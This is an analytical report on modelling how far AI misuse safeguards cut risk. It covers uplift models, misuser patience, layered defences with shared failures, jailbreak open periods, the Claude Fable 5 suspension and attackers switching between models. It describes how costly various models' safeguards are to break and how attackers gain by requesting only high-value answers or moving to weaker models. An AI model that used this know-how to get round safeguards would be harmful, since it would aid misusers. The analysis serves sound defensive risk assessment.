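Clymer and colleagues built what they call an uplift model to convert the time that safeguards add to a misuser's project into risk. Its central idea is that people may give up when a project takes longer. If safeguards add a month, anyone who would have abandoned the project during that month no longer succeeds.

### The uplift model

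The model has seven inputs:

- a, the expected number of misuse attempts a year
- D, the expected damage per successful attempt
- T, the time a misuser will invest before giving up, which varies from person to person and so has a distribution, f_T(t)
- p_none(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after t hours or days of work if no AI assistant exists
- p_pre(t), the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards
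- Q, the number of requests a misuser makes per day when the assistant refuses nothing
- E(r), the total time a misuser spends getting round the safeguards to have r requests answered

Threat experts estimate a, D, T and p_none, and use tests of the AI model's capabilities to estimate p_pre and Q. E(r) comes from tests in which people are paid to break the safeguards. Each tester works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer grades every answer from 0 to 1 against what the unguarded assistant would have given. The developer then adds the time for bans, combines the testers' records into one curve and extends it beyond the length of the test. Testers may take the requests in any order and learn the grade of each answer, whereas a novice has to ask in the order his project demands and often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Both differences make E(r) lower than the effort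 a novice would need, which is the cautious direction for a risk estimate.

The risk in any scenario is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries, given how long each person keeps going. Suppose half quit after 100 hours, by which point the chance of success is 2%, and half after 500 hours, by which point it is 20%. The average chance is 11%. With ten attempts a year and $1 million of damage per success, the risk is $1.1 million a year.

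Putting p_none into the formula gives R_none, the risk without the assistant, and putting in p_post, the success curve with safeguards, gives R_post. The uplift is R_post − R_none. The published formula for R_none uses p_pre instead of p_none. This looks like a misprint, because Clymer and colleagues define p_none but never use it in a formula, and because using p_pre would make an assistant with no safeguards appear to add no risk.

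Nobody measures p_post directly. Clymer and colleagues derive it from the unguarded curve:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r/Q is the time that r requests take without safeguards. In the earlier example of bans, a project needs 50 requests at one a day, and four bans add 20 days. The misuser now has the same chance of success after 70 days that he would have had after 50 days with an unguarded assistant. Repeating this for every r moves the whole success curve to the right along the time axis, much as a stricter building code moves a fragility curve to the right along the axis of ground shaking.

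A building code shifts the curve by multiplying the median capacity by a constant k. A safeguard does the same only if it adds the same amount of time to every request. Bans after every 12 requests come close to this. They add about 0.4 days to each request, which would otherwise take a day, so any project takes about 1.4 times as long. A project with 50 requests takes 70 days, and one with 200 takes 280. If the obstacle is instead a universal jailbreak that takes 20 days to find and then works on everything, the 50-request project still takes 70 days, but the 200-request project takes only 220. A modeller who knows only the added time on a short project therefore can't work out the added time on a long one.

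T and E also have to use the same measure of time. Expert testers report working hours, while a ban delays a misuser by calendar days, during which they may do other useful work or lose interest.

### From uplift to a modifier

The uplift comes out in deaths or dollars a year, whereas a modifier has to be a factor. A natural definition uses three risks from the same model:

m = (R_post − R_none) / (R_pre − R_none)

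The modifier m is the share of the AI system's added risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, so it is 1 if they remove none of that risk and 0 if they remove all of it. The risk to enter in the larger model is R_none + m × (R_pre − R_none). Clymer and colleagues don't compute m, but their model includes every term needed to do so. If a and D are the same in all three risks, they cancel out of the ratio, which helps because they are among the hardest inputs to estimate.

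The cancelling only works if all three risks come from the same model. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, estimates the annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. Its central estimates are 0.15% without advanced AI help (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% if AI systems passed two capability thresholds and nobody added mitigations (0.15% to 13%). Eleven expert and forecaster reviewers gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. If another study put the risk with safeguards at 0.3%, the modifier would be 0.18 using Righetti's figures and 0.40 using the reviewers' medians.

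Capability tests don't supply the missing risk estimates either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future trial showed that AI access improved laboratory performance fivefold. A modeller who multiplied the baseline risk by five would make the increase in risk four times as large as the forecasters' estimate.

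The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey on epidemic risk is one of the few cases where the same people estimated all three quantities. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and falling back to 0.4% with mitigations. The modifier is (0.4 − 0.3) / (1.25 − 0.3), or about 0.11. The mitigations included screening of DNA orders, so the modifier for safeguards on the AI models alone would be higher. The estimate is also imprecise, because the numerator is the difference between two small rounded numbers. If 0.3% could be anything from 0.25% to 0.35%, and 0.4% anything from 0.35% to 0.45%, the modifier could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

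### Added hours and the misuser's patience

A simple case shows how hours become a modifier. Suppose that success takes a fixed amount of work, that the risk without AI is negligible, and that T follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks. In an exponential distribution, people are as likely to quit in any one hour as in any other, however long they have already worked. The share still working after t hours is exp(−t/400). If the project takes s hours with an unguarded assistant and s + E hours with a safeguarded one, then:

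m = exp(−(s + E)/400) / exp(−s/400) = exp(−E/400)

The length of the project cancels, so the modifier depends only on the time the safeguard adds. Seven hours, roughly what the UK institute's experts needed for the stronger of their two systems, gives a modifier of 0.98. If a novice took ten times as long, or 70 hours, the modifier would be 0.84. A thousand hours, a little below the cautious bound from Anthropic's bounty on its over-strict prototype, gives 0.08. A safeguard forty times harder to break than its predecessor might therefore remove only 2% of the added risk, because seven hours is a small addition for someone prepared to work for ten weeks.

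The 400-hour mean and the exponential shape are both invented. Even the 7 hours is a single observation. As calculated earlier, it is compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 to 275 hours, which puts the modifier between 0.995 and 0.50.

The AI Security Institute asks what thresholds a developer could set on measured safeguard strength for a given level of risk, and the formula can be solved in reverse to find them. On these assumptions, halving the added risk requires about 277 hours of added time, and cutting it by 90% requires about 921 hours.

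These figures treat E as the same for everyone, but Clymer and colleagues define it as a random variable. Some people find a jailbreak in an afternoon and others never do. If the time to break a safeguard is exponentially distributed with mean μ, the average modifier is 1/(1 + μ/400).

| Average added time | Everyone needs exactly this long | Time varies exponentially around the average |
|---|---|---|
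| 7 hours | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 70 hours | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Variation in the time to break hardly matters for weak safeguards, but it more than triples the remaining risk for the strong one, because most of that risk comes from the few attackers who get through early by luck or skill. The average time to break, which testers tend to report, therefore makes strong safeguards look more effective than they are.

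Patience varies too. The next table keeps the added time fixed for everyone and changes the average time that misusers will invest.

| Added time | Casual misusers (mean 100 hours) | Mean 400 hours | Determined misusers (mean 4,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 70 hours | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 hours | under 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.78 |

Seventy added hours halve the risk from casual misusers but barely reduce the risk from determined ones. A modifier therefore depends on both the safeguard and the population of misusers, just as a building's modifier for annual loss depended on how often its town felt strong shaking.

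Real populations include people with different levels of patience, and using their average gives the wrong modifier. Take 100 attempts at a project that needs 200 hours with an unguarded assistant, 90 of them by casual misusers and 10 by determined ones. About 12 casual and 9.5 determined attempts succeed. If a safeguard adds 1,000 hours, virtually no casual attempts succeed, but about 7.4 determined ones still do, so the modifier is 0.34. The group's average patience is 490 hours, which would give 0.13 in the formula.

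### Why the risk stops at the no-AI level

Most projects can be done without AI, but they take longer. Suppose this one takes 1,000 hours without an assistant and 200 with an unguarded one, with T again exponential with a mean of 400 hours. The chance of success is 8% without AI and 61% with it. A safeguard that adds 70 hours lowers the 61% to 51%, so the modifier is (51 − 8)/(61 − 8) = 0.81, close to the 0.84 from the simpler formula.

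If the safeguard adds 1,000 hours, the rule for p_post puts the project at 1,200 hours. The chance of success falls to 5%, below the 8% without AI, and the modifier becomes slightly negative, as if the safeguarded assistant made the world safer than no assistant. A misuser who finds the assistant useless can still do the work without it, so his chance should not fall below p_none. The equations of Clymer and colleagues don't impose this floor, so a modeller has to add it by using the higher of the two success curves at each point. In the example, the modifier then reaches zero at 800 added hours, which is all the time the assistant could save, and stays there if the safeguard is strengthened further.

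Some misusers might spend weeks on failed jailbreaks before turning to methods that don't involve the assistant, and would then do worse than if it had never existed. That reduction in risk is too speculative to credit to a developer.

The floor also depends on which other models a refused misuser can turn to. If an equally capable assistant has safeguards that are easy to break, the misuser can fall back on that assistant instead of a library. Clymer and colleagues compare a release with a world that has no AI assistant. To measure what its own release adds, a developer should instead include rival models in R_none. This shrinks the uplift, sometimes to almost nothing, without making anyone safer.

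### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues state six assumptions behind their model. They concede that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative.

| Assumption | What goes wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| Novices succeed only after at least two weeks of work | The model misses quick projects altogether |
| The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year | The model misses people whom AI attracts or safeguards deter |
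| Attempts are independent | The average loss can still be right, but the worst years are worse than the model suggests |
| AI affects risk only through the time a project takes | The model misses more damaging attacks and better-chosen targets |
| Misusers make the same requests in the same order, with or without safeguards | Misusers who ask only for the most valuable help evade safeguards more cheaply |
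| Misusers want a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | An AI agent that does the work itself can speed up a project |

The assumption about requests probably matters most for the modifier, because safeguards look stronger than they are when it fails. In the example, 50 answers save the misuser 800 hours. If each answer takes 12 hours of evasion, a misuser who gets all 50 needs 800 hours (200 of work and 600 of evasion), which gives a modifier of 0.10. But if ten of the answers account for 500 of the 800 hours saved, a misuser who asks only for those ten needs 620 hours (500 of work and 120 of evasion), and the modifier rises to 0.25. Testers who must get through a whole set of requests won't discover this unless the developer also works out which answers save the most time.

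The assumption of a fixed number of attempts is harder to defend as realistic. SaferAI distinguishes three ways in which AI can raise cyber risk: a higher chance of success per attack, more attacks, and attacks on larger and better-defended victims. The uplift model includes only the first. Righetti also assumes that AI can increase the number of people who try. He estimates that, among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, the share who would attempt an attack in a given year doubles from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million.

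If AI leads more people to attempt misuse, the number of attempts, a, no longer cancels. Suppose the assistant doubles the number of attempts and its safeguards deter nobody from starting. Even safeguards that return everyone to the 8% chance of success without AI would then leave about 7% of the added risk, because twice as many people are trying. Safeguards that also deter people from starting would reduce risk more than the model predicts. Whether the model overestimates or underestimates the effect of safeguards therefore depends on how many would-be misusers give up before they start.

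Expected losses add up whether or not attempts are independent, so assuming independence doesn't change m as long as each attempt has the right chance of success. A leaked jailbreak raises that chance for everyone at once, and Clymer and colleagues simulate this case separately.

### Dollar costs and the attacker's budget

Where testers report a price and not a time, a modeller can compare it with the attacker's budget. The calculation uses the fragility formula from the concrete frames, with money in place of ground shaking. Suppose that attackers' budgets have a median of $1,000 and a log-spread of 1.5, so that about two-thirds of attackers have between $220 and $4,500. Suppose also that the cost of breaking a given safeguard varies around its median θ with a spread of 1. The probability that a randomly chosen attacker can afford to break it is:

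P(breach) = Φ(ln(1,000/θ) / √(1.5² + 1²))

The square root combines the variation among attackers with the variation in the safeguard, much as FEMA's β combines two kinds of spread. This probability can serve as the modifier if attackers who break the safeguard get all of the assistant's help, the others get none, and richer attackers are no more dangerous than poorer ones. If richer attackers are more dangerous, the modifier should be higher.

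For chemical misuse, the *AI Security Leaderboard* gives costs of $102 for Grok 4.5, $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and over $14,200 each for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The second row of the table uses these costs as medians, and the other rows change only the median budget.

| Median budget | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.50 | 0.27 | at most 0.003 |
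| $1,000 | 0.90 | 0.74 | at most 0.07 |
| $10,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 | at most 0.42 |
| $100,000 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | at most 0.86 |

Gemini's safeguards cost three times as much to break as Grok's. That difference nearly halves the risk from attackers with about $100 but has almost no effect on the risk from those with $10,000. The strongest safeguards protect well in the second row and rather little in the last. The assumed budget affects the result at least as much as the safeguard does, and it is invented, because no source supplies a distribution of what would-be misusers can spend. The $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues use comes from their definition of a novice, not from data on real offenders.

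The two spreads are invented too. The costs are FAR.AI's estimates, but they are averages, not medians. A lognormal cost with a spread of 1 has an average about 1.65 times its median, so a $102 average corresponds to a median of about $62. The following table returns the median budget to $1,000 and shows the effect of changing one choice at a time.

| Choice | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
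|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.90 | 0.74 | at most 0.07 |
| Convert FAR.AI's averages to medians | 0.94 | 0.82 | at most 0.12 |
| Spread of breaking cost 2 instead of 1 | 0.82 | 0.68 | at most 0.14 |
| Attacker tests every candidate in full, with no quick screen | 0.57 | 0.25 | at most 0.07 |

The models stay in the same order under every change, but the sizes of their modifiers vary. Gemini's modifier falls from 0.74 to 0.25 when only the attacker's search becomes less sophisticated. "At most" also holds only for FAR.AI's search method.

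Better tests could replace the invented spread in the effort needed to break a safeguard. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tests how AI agents assist with illicit tasks over several turns of conversation and measures the effort to the first jailbreak within a fixed budget. It counts a jailbreak only when the agent has completed every phase of the harmful task, which is closer to a misuser's project than a single answered question. It then applies survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a patient dies or relapses, to produce a discovery curve. This curve shows the share of tests that have ended in a jailbreak as effort grows. The method can also use censored results, from tests that exhaust the budget without a jailbreak. A modeller could read both the median and the spread from the curve, but they would describe variation among harmful tasks under one automated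 attacker. Variation among human attackers would still need a separate estimate.

When a safeguard has been measured in both hours and dollars, a modeller should not multiply the two modifiers, because both describe the effort of finding a jailbreak and many attackers can spend money to save time. Multiplying the 0.84 for 70 hours by Gemini's 0.74 would give 0.62 and count the same barrier twice. A modeller can instead convert both measurements into a single unit, such as dollars, and compare the total with attackers' budgets. That conversion requires a value for an attacker's time, which would be another guess.

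## Do layered safeguards multiply, and how long does their protection last?

Refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring are different barriers, so multiplying their modifiers seems more justified than multiplying two measurements of one barrier. If each of three layers lets through 10% of misuse, multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this multiplication as the basis of all layered defence, but adds that the result needs correcting wherever the layers don't fail independently.

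### Failures with a shared cause

A power station with three backup pumps gets much less protection than multiplication suggests if one flood can drown all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the usual way to allow for it is the beta-factor method. The factor β is the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause defeating every layer at once. For n layers that each fail with probability p:

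P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If three layers each fail 10% of the time and a fifth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three (β = 0.2), the whole stack fails about 2% of the time (0.02 + 0.08³). That is about 20 times the 0.1% we would get by multiplying the three failure rates.

| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | β = 0 (independent) | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 1 (always fail together) |
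|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.05% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.5% | 2.00% | 10% |

With a β of 0.2, going from three layers to ten barely changes the result, because the common cause alone defeats every layer 2% of the time. The two extreme entries in the bottom row come from Dung and Mai (2025), *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, which compares seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm against seven ways the techniques could fail, and tentatively concludes that many of the techniques share failure modes. The analysis is theoretical and concerns the AI's own behaviour more than misuse, so it can't supply a β for a misuse model.

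Several safeguards in a commercial AI system could fail from a common cause. Anthropic generated the training examples for its first input and output classifiers from one set of written rules, so both classifiers would probably miss a topic that the rules omit. A stolen account belonging to a vetted specialist gets past the identity check and may also face looser classifiers. Unlike floods, misusers also look for weaknesses that several layers share.

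### Measured overlap between layers

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an AI agent may take a proposed action, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions the checks should block. One layer used 174 fixed text-matching rules, and the others used language models as judges.

Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. If their errors were independent, the second judge would have missed about 6 of the first one's 59, but it missed 29. The fixed rules missed 13.4% of all the actions and 7 of the same 59. Once the first judge is in place, the second judge's modifier is therefore 0.49 instead of 0.105, while the rules' modifier is 0.12, close to the 0.134 they have alone. In the beta-factor formula, the overlap between the two judges corresponds to a β of about 0.46.

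Yang also converts each stack into the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. The two judges were worth ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. All four judges together were worth fewer than two layers, and choosing judges from different companies helped little. The rules plus one judge were worth between 1.8 and 2.1 layers.

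Improving one layer may not improve the stack. Yang extended the rules, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught none of the actions that a stack of three judges had let through. Miss rates also depend on how referrals to human reviewers are scored. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions, and its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. A modeller should therefore count referrals as catches only when somebody reviews the cases in time.

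The favourable result for the rules depends on only seven shared misses, and Yang's statistical tests did not establish independence. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions outside the area they were written for. Also, nobody was trying to evade the checks.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model that refuses little, using an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard it faced. With no safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of attempts. Six of the safeguards, tested one at a time, left the rate between 65% and 75%. The seventh, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, cut it to 3%.

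| What the attacker faced | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% |
| Best of the six weaker safeguards, alone | 65% |
| All six weaker safeguards together | 57% |
| The six together, as estimated from separate tests | 47% |
| The classifier alone | 3% |
| All seven together | 2% |

The 47% estimate is the share of requests on which every layer failed when attacked separately, and the real stack failed on a larger share. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of the six weaker safeguards, and no pair beat its stronger member alone. The difference between the classifier alone and all seven layers is too small to distinguish from chance.

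Multiplying the attack success rates for the six weaker safeguards gives 14%, but the measured rate with all six combined was 57%. Most of that error comes from ignoring the unguarded model's success rate of 74%. Dividing each rate by 74% to get a modifier, then multiplying 74% by all six modifiers, gives about 64%, which is slightly too pessimistic. This is only weak evidence that safeguards multiply, though, because only one of the six had a clear effect by itself.

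The classifier's result also depended on the attacker. Against a second kind of automated attack, which had about a thirtieth of the search budget, it let through 19% instead of 3%. A modeller who used 3% for both attacks would have understated the remaining misuse from the second about sixfold.

Part of the overlap between layers comes from the requests. The model gives some kinds of harmful help readily and other kinds rarely, whichever safeguards surround it. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that this difference explained 71% of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards, and 34% on a second model that refuses more. A risk model can treat it as a common cause even though the safeguards share no defect. For a given scenario, it matters most whether the project needs the kinds of help that the model gives readily.

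Layering safeguards also makes a model refuse more harmless requests. The unprotected model refused 8% of one harmless set. When the seven safeguards were run separately, 60% of the requests were refused under at least one of them, but the full stack refused 83%. On a harder set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398. No company could sell such a product, so it would have to loosen or remove layers, and would then lose the protection measured for the full stack.

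These are small, old models, and commercial stacks may behave differently. But overlap may increase as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research showing that the errors of many pairs of AI models become more correlated as they become more capable. If so, a β measured on one generation of AI classifiers could be too low for the next.

The best input for a risk model is therefore the result of testing the whole stack under attack. Without such a test, a modeller can use the strongest layer's modifier as a cautious value and report a range for any additional protection from the other layers. For three layers that each fail 10% of the time, varying β from 0.05 to 0.5 gives a joint failure rate between 0.6% and 5%.

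### Why the modifier changes from week to week

A safeguard can lose most of its strength on the day someone publishes a jailbreak, and regain it when the developer repairs the flaw. A house, by contrast, weakens slowly through rot and corrosion, and an inspection usually stays roughly valid for years. Clymer and colleagues point out that far more people can search for jailbreaks after a release than before it. Many have no harmful project in mind but may share what they find with people who do.

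A simple way to model this is to give the safeguard two states, intact and open. Suppose the intact safeguard has a modifier of 0.05, and that an open universal jailbreak removes all protection, for a modifier of 1. If a jailbreak stays open for 10 days in every 110, the average modifier is:

(100 × 0.05 + 10 × 1) / 110 ≈ 0.14

Two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the 10 open days. The next table keeps the 100 intact days and changes the other two numbers.

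| Modifier while intact | Open 1 day at a time | Open 10 days | Open 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

If repairs take 10 days, making the intact safeguard five times stronger, from 0.05 to 0.01, reduces the average only from 0.14 to 0.10. Cutting the repair time to one day instead reduces it to 0.06. Tests before release provide some information about the strength of the intact safeguard but almost none about the repair time.

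How long a safeguard stays intact depends on how hard people search for jailbreaks as well as on the safeguard itself. The bounty on Anthropic's over-strict prototype put the average time to a full jailbreak above about 1,570 hours. If the average were exactly 1,570 hours, a safeguard would last about 100 days if people spent a combined 16 hours a day looking for a jailbreak. With ten times as much searching, it would last about 10 days, and the average modifier would be 0.53 if repairs took 10 days. A popular product can therefore have a worse modifier than an obscure one with identical safeguards.

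An open jailbreak may not raise the modifier all the way to 1, since perhaps only half of misusers hear about it, or monitoring still catches some of them. But a leak may also attract people who would otherwise not have tried. If attempts are three times as frequent on open days as on intact ones, the average in the example rises from 0.14 to 0.32.

The average also doesn't show when jailbreaks are open or for how long. An open jailbreak is like a breach in a levee, and a year with two long-lasting jailbreaks could be far worse than the average year. An insurer that wants to estimate the 1-in-100-year loss would have to simulate the open periods instead of using 0.14 throughout.

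Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that shortens open periods in several ways. The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. It retrains the assistant and the classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. Throughout the deployment, it also pays testers to look for jailbreaks as a misuser would, including on social media and black markets.

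A test can understate the effect of these repairs, because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it to get every request answered in one afternoon, before the daily repair. A misuser working on a project can use only a few answers a day, so the repair would block the rest. Clymer and colleagues therefore run the repair during the test after every three answers or 24 hours, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are too rare for this to yield much data, the developer can make several variations of each one it finds, give them to different testers and see how well the repairs work against them. Repairs that stop only the exact wording of a published jailbreak would appear to shorten the open period without actually doing so.

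### Simulating a sudden failure

Clymer and colleagues simulate how risk changes between a jailbreak and its repair, whereas a time average assumes that risk jumps as soon as the jailbreak appears and falls again with the repair. Their model draws random start dates for misuse attempts over a long deployment, then makes the safeguards fail completely on a chosen day. Each attempt in progress keeps its current chance of success, which then grows at the faster rate of an assistant without safeguards. The model weights each attempt by the chance that the person has not yet given up, counts the successes on each day, and repeats the simulation many times.

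Risk takes time to build after a jailbreak appears. In a hypothetical case, a project takes 12 weeks with an unguarded assistant and 60 weeks with a guarded one. When the jailbreak appears, someone who has already worked for 40 weeks with the guarded assistant is two-thirds done and needs only 4 more weeks, while someone who starts that day needs 12. The first extra successes therefore come from the few people who have persisted, and the risk reaches its new level only when the newcomers start to finish.

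In the earlier example from Clymer and colleagues, the annual risk crossed the developer's threshold after three months, and the assumed response time was one month.

That margin is smaller than it looks, because the three months start when the jailbreak appears, while the one month starts when the developer discovers that risk is rising. A developer that learned of the jailbreak ten weeks late would miss the deadline. If a criminal keeps a jailbreak to himself, the developer has no public post to find, but far fewer people can use it to get past the safeguard.

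The simulation depends on three assumptions. The first, which is cautious, is that an assistant with broken safeguards behaves exactly like one that never had any. The second is that the speed of a person's progress depends only on their current chance of success and on the assistant available, not on how they got that far. The third, which is the least cautious, is that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. If a leak led to a rush of new attempts, the risk would cross the threshold sooner.

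### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led to a government order against a commercial model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

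Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, contacted US officials on the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios' sources said Amazon shared a report showing that it had jailbroken the model and reached abilities that posed a national security threat. At least five other companies also called officials. On 12 June, after failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, the government imposed export controls on both versions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

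The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

The government was concerned that the jailbreak gave access to abilities no other public model had. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

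Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the jailbreak narrow and non-universal. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over such a finding, new releases by all leading developers would essentially halt.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same vulnerabilities, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones found them too, among them GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. In one case, Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that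 the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the help in Amazon's report added little risk, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic also ran the tests itself. It says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

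Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more requests from people doing routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, but users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

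In modelling terms, the dispute was about how far the modifier should rise while this jailbreak was open. In the two-state example, a universal jailbreak open for 10 days raises the average modifier from 0.05 to 0.14. A narrow jailbreak that raised the modifier only to 0.07 for the same 10 days would raise the average to about 0.052, an increase nearly fifty times smaller. A model with only intact and open states would assign both jailbreaks the same modifier, so it needs at least one state for partial failure. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale that could help define such states.

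The episode shows that the risk model also needs a suspended state, in which the AI model itself adds no risk because nobody can use it. Here that state lasted more than two weeks. If the jailbreak had instead been universal and had stayed open for the 18 days between the order and its lifting, the average in the example would have been about 0.19. The risk model should apply the 99% figure only to the reported technique, because the figure doesn't cover jailbreaks that people find later. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal one.

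### Misusers who switch to another model

When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. This matters for risk models because a person refused by one model can often ask another.

Strong safeguards on one AI model may push attackers toward others, much as a higher levee on one bank of a river can push more water over the other. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* predicts that a refused attacker will probably try several models until he gives up, attracts the attention of security staff, or finds one he can break. FAR.AI concludes that overall security depends heavily on the weakest leading models attackers can reach. In its tests, the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold.

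A market-wide model has to follow the people whom each safeguard stops. Suppose that every misuser starts with model A, and that a share d of those it stops moves on to model B, then to model C. If Nⱼ is the share of all misusers who reach model j, mⱼ is the share of those who get its help, and cⱼ is the value of that help compared with A's, then:

market-wide modifier = N₁m₁c₁ + N₂m₂c₂ + N₃m₃c₃, with Nⱼ₊₁ = d × Nⱼ × (1 − mⱼ)

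In the extortion scenario, an AI system without safeguards adds 5 successful attacks a year. Suppose model A has a modifier of 0.05, and model B is equally capable but has a modifier of 0.74, the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro against attackers with a median budget of $1,000. Model C is an open-weight model with no working safeguards, and its help is 40% as useful to attackers as A's or B's. Suppose also that 60% of the people stopped at each model try the next one. All these assumptions are illustrative.

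| Case | Added successes a year | Market-wide modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 60% switch at each step | 2.54 | 0.51 |
| Same, with A five times stronger (0.01) | 2.43 | 0.49 |
| Same, with B as strong as A (both 0.05) | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| Same, with B as strong as A and C as capable as A | 2.02 | 0.40 |

Going by Model A's modifier alone, its safeguards seem to remove 95% of the added risk, but total risk falls by only about half once people can switch models. Making A's safeguards five times stronger then barely reduces the remaining risk, while raising B's to A's level cuts it by more than half. After that, most of the remaining risk comes from the open-weight model, and it grows as that model catches up.

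Well-informed misusers would skip A and start with B, the model that gives them the best chance, which would raise the market-wide modifier to at least 0.74. Casual misusers may give up after the first refusal, and for them A's own modifier of 0.05 is nearly right. Nobody appears to have measured how many people switch, so d is a guess. Trying several models also gives several developers a chance to notice the misuse, although each sees only its own part of the activity unless they share information.

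When the data are costs, the relevant price for any kind of help is the lowest cost of breaking a model that can provide it. If Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 could both give the chemical help a misuser needs, the price would be FAR.AI's $102 for Grok, not the $14,200 or more for Fable 5. At a median budget of $1,000, the modifier would then be 0.90 instead of at most 0.07. If only Fable 5 could give the help, the higher price would apply.

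In the Fable 5 dispute, blocking help that eight other models could give reduces total risk very little, which supports Anthropic's view of the reported jailbreak. But the government was concerned about abilities that only a Mythos-level model has. There is no other model to switch to for those, so the safeguard's own modifier applies almost in full. It stops applying once another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

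A misuser who can switch between models needs only one of them to be open at any time. If three equally capable models were each open for 10 days in every 110, at unrelated times, at least one would be open about 25% of the time instead of 9%. If a single jailbreak worked on all three and their developers repaired it together, the figure would stay at 9%, and a misuser refused by one model would gain nothing by switching to another. Shared weaknesses make a stack of layers on one model less protective, but across rival models they can reduce the time when at least one model is open. However, each working jailbreak then affects more of the market.

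## Can safeguard quality be scored on one comparable scale?

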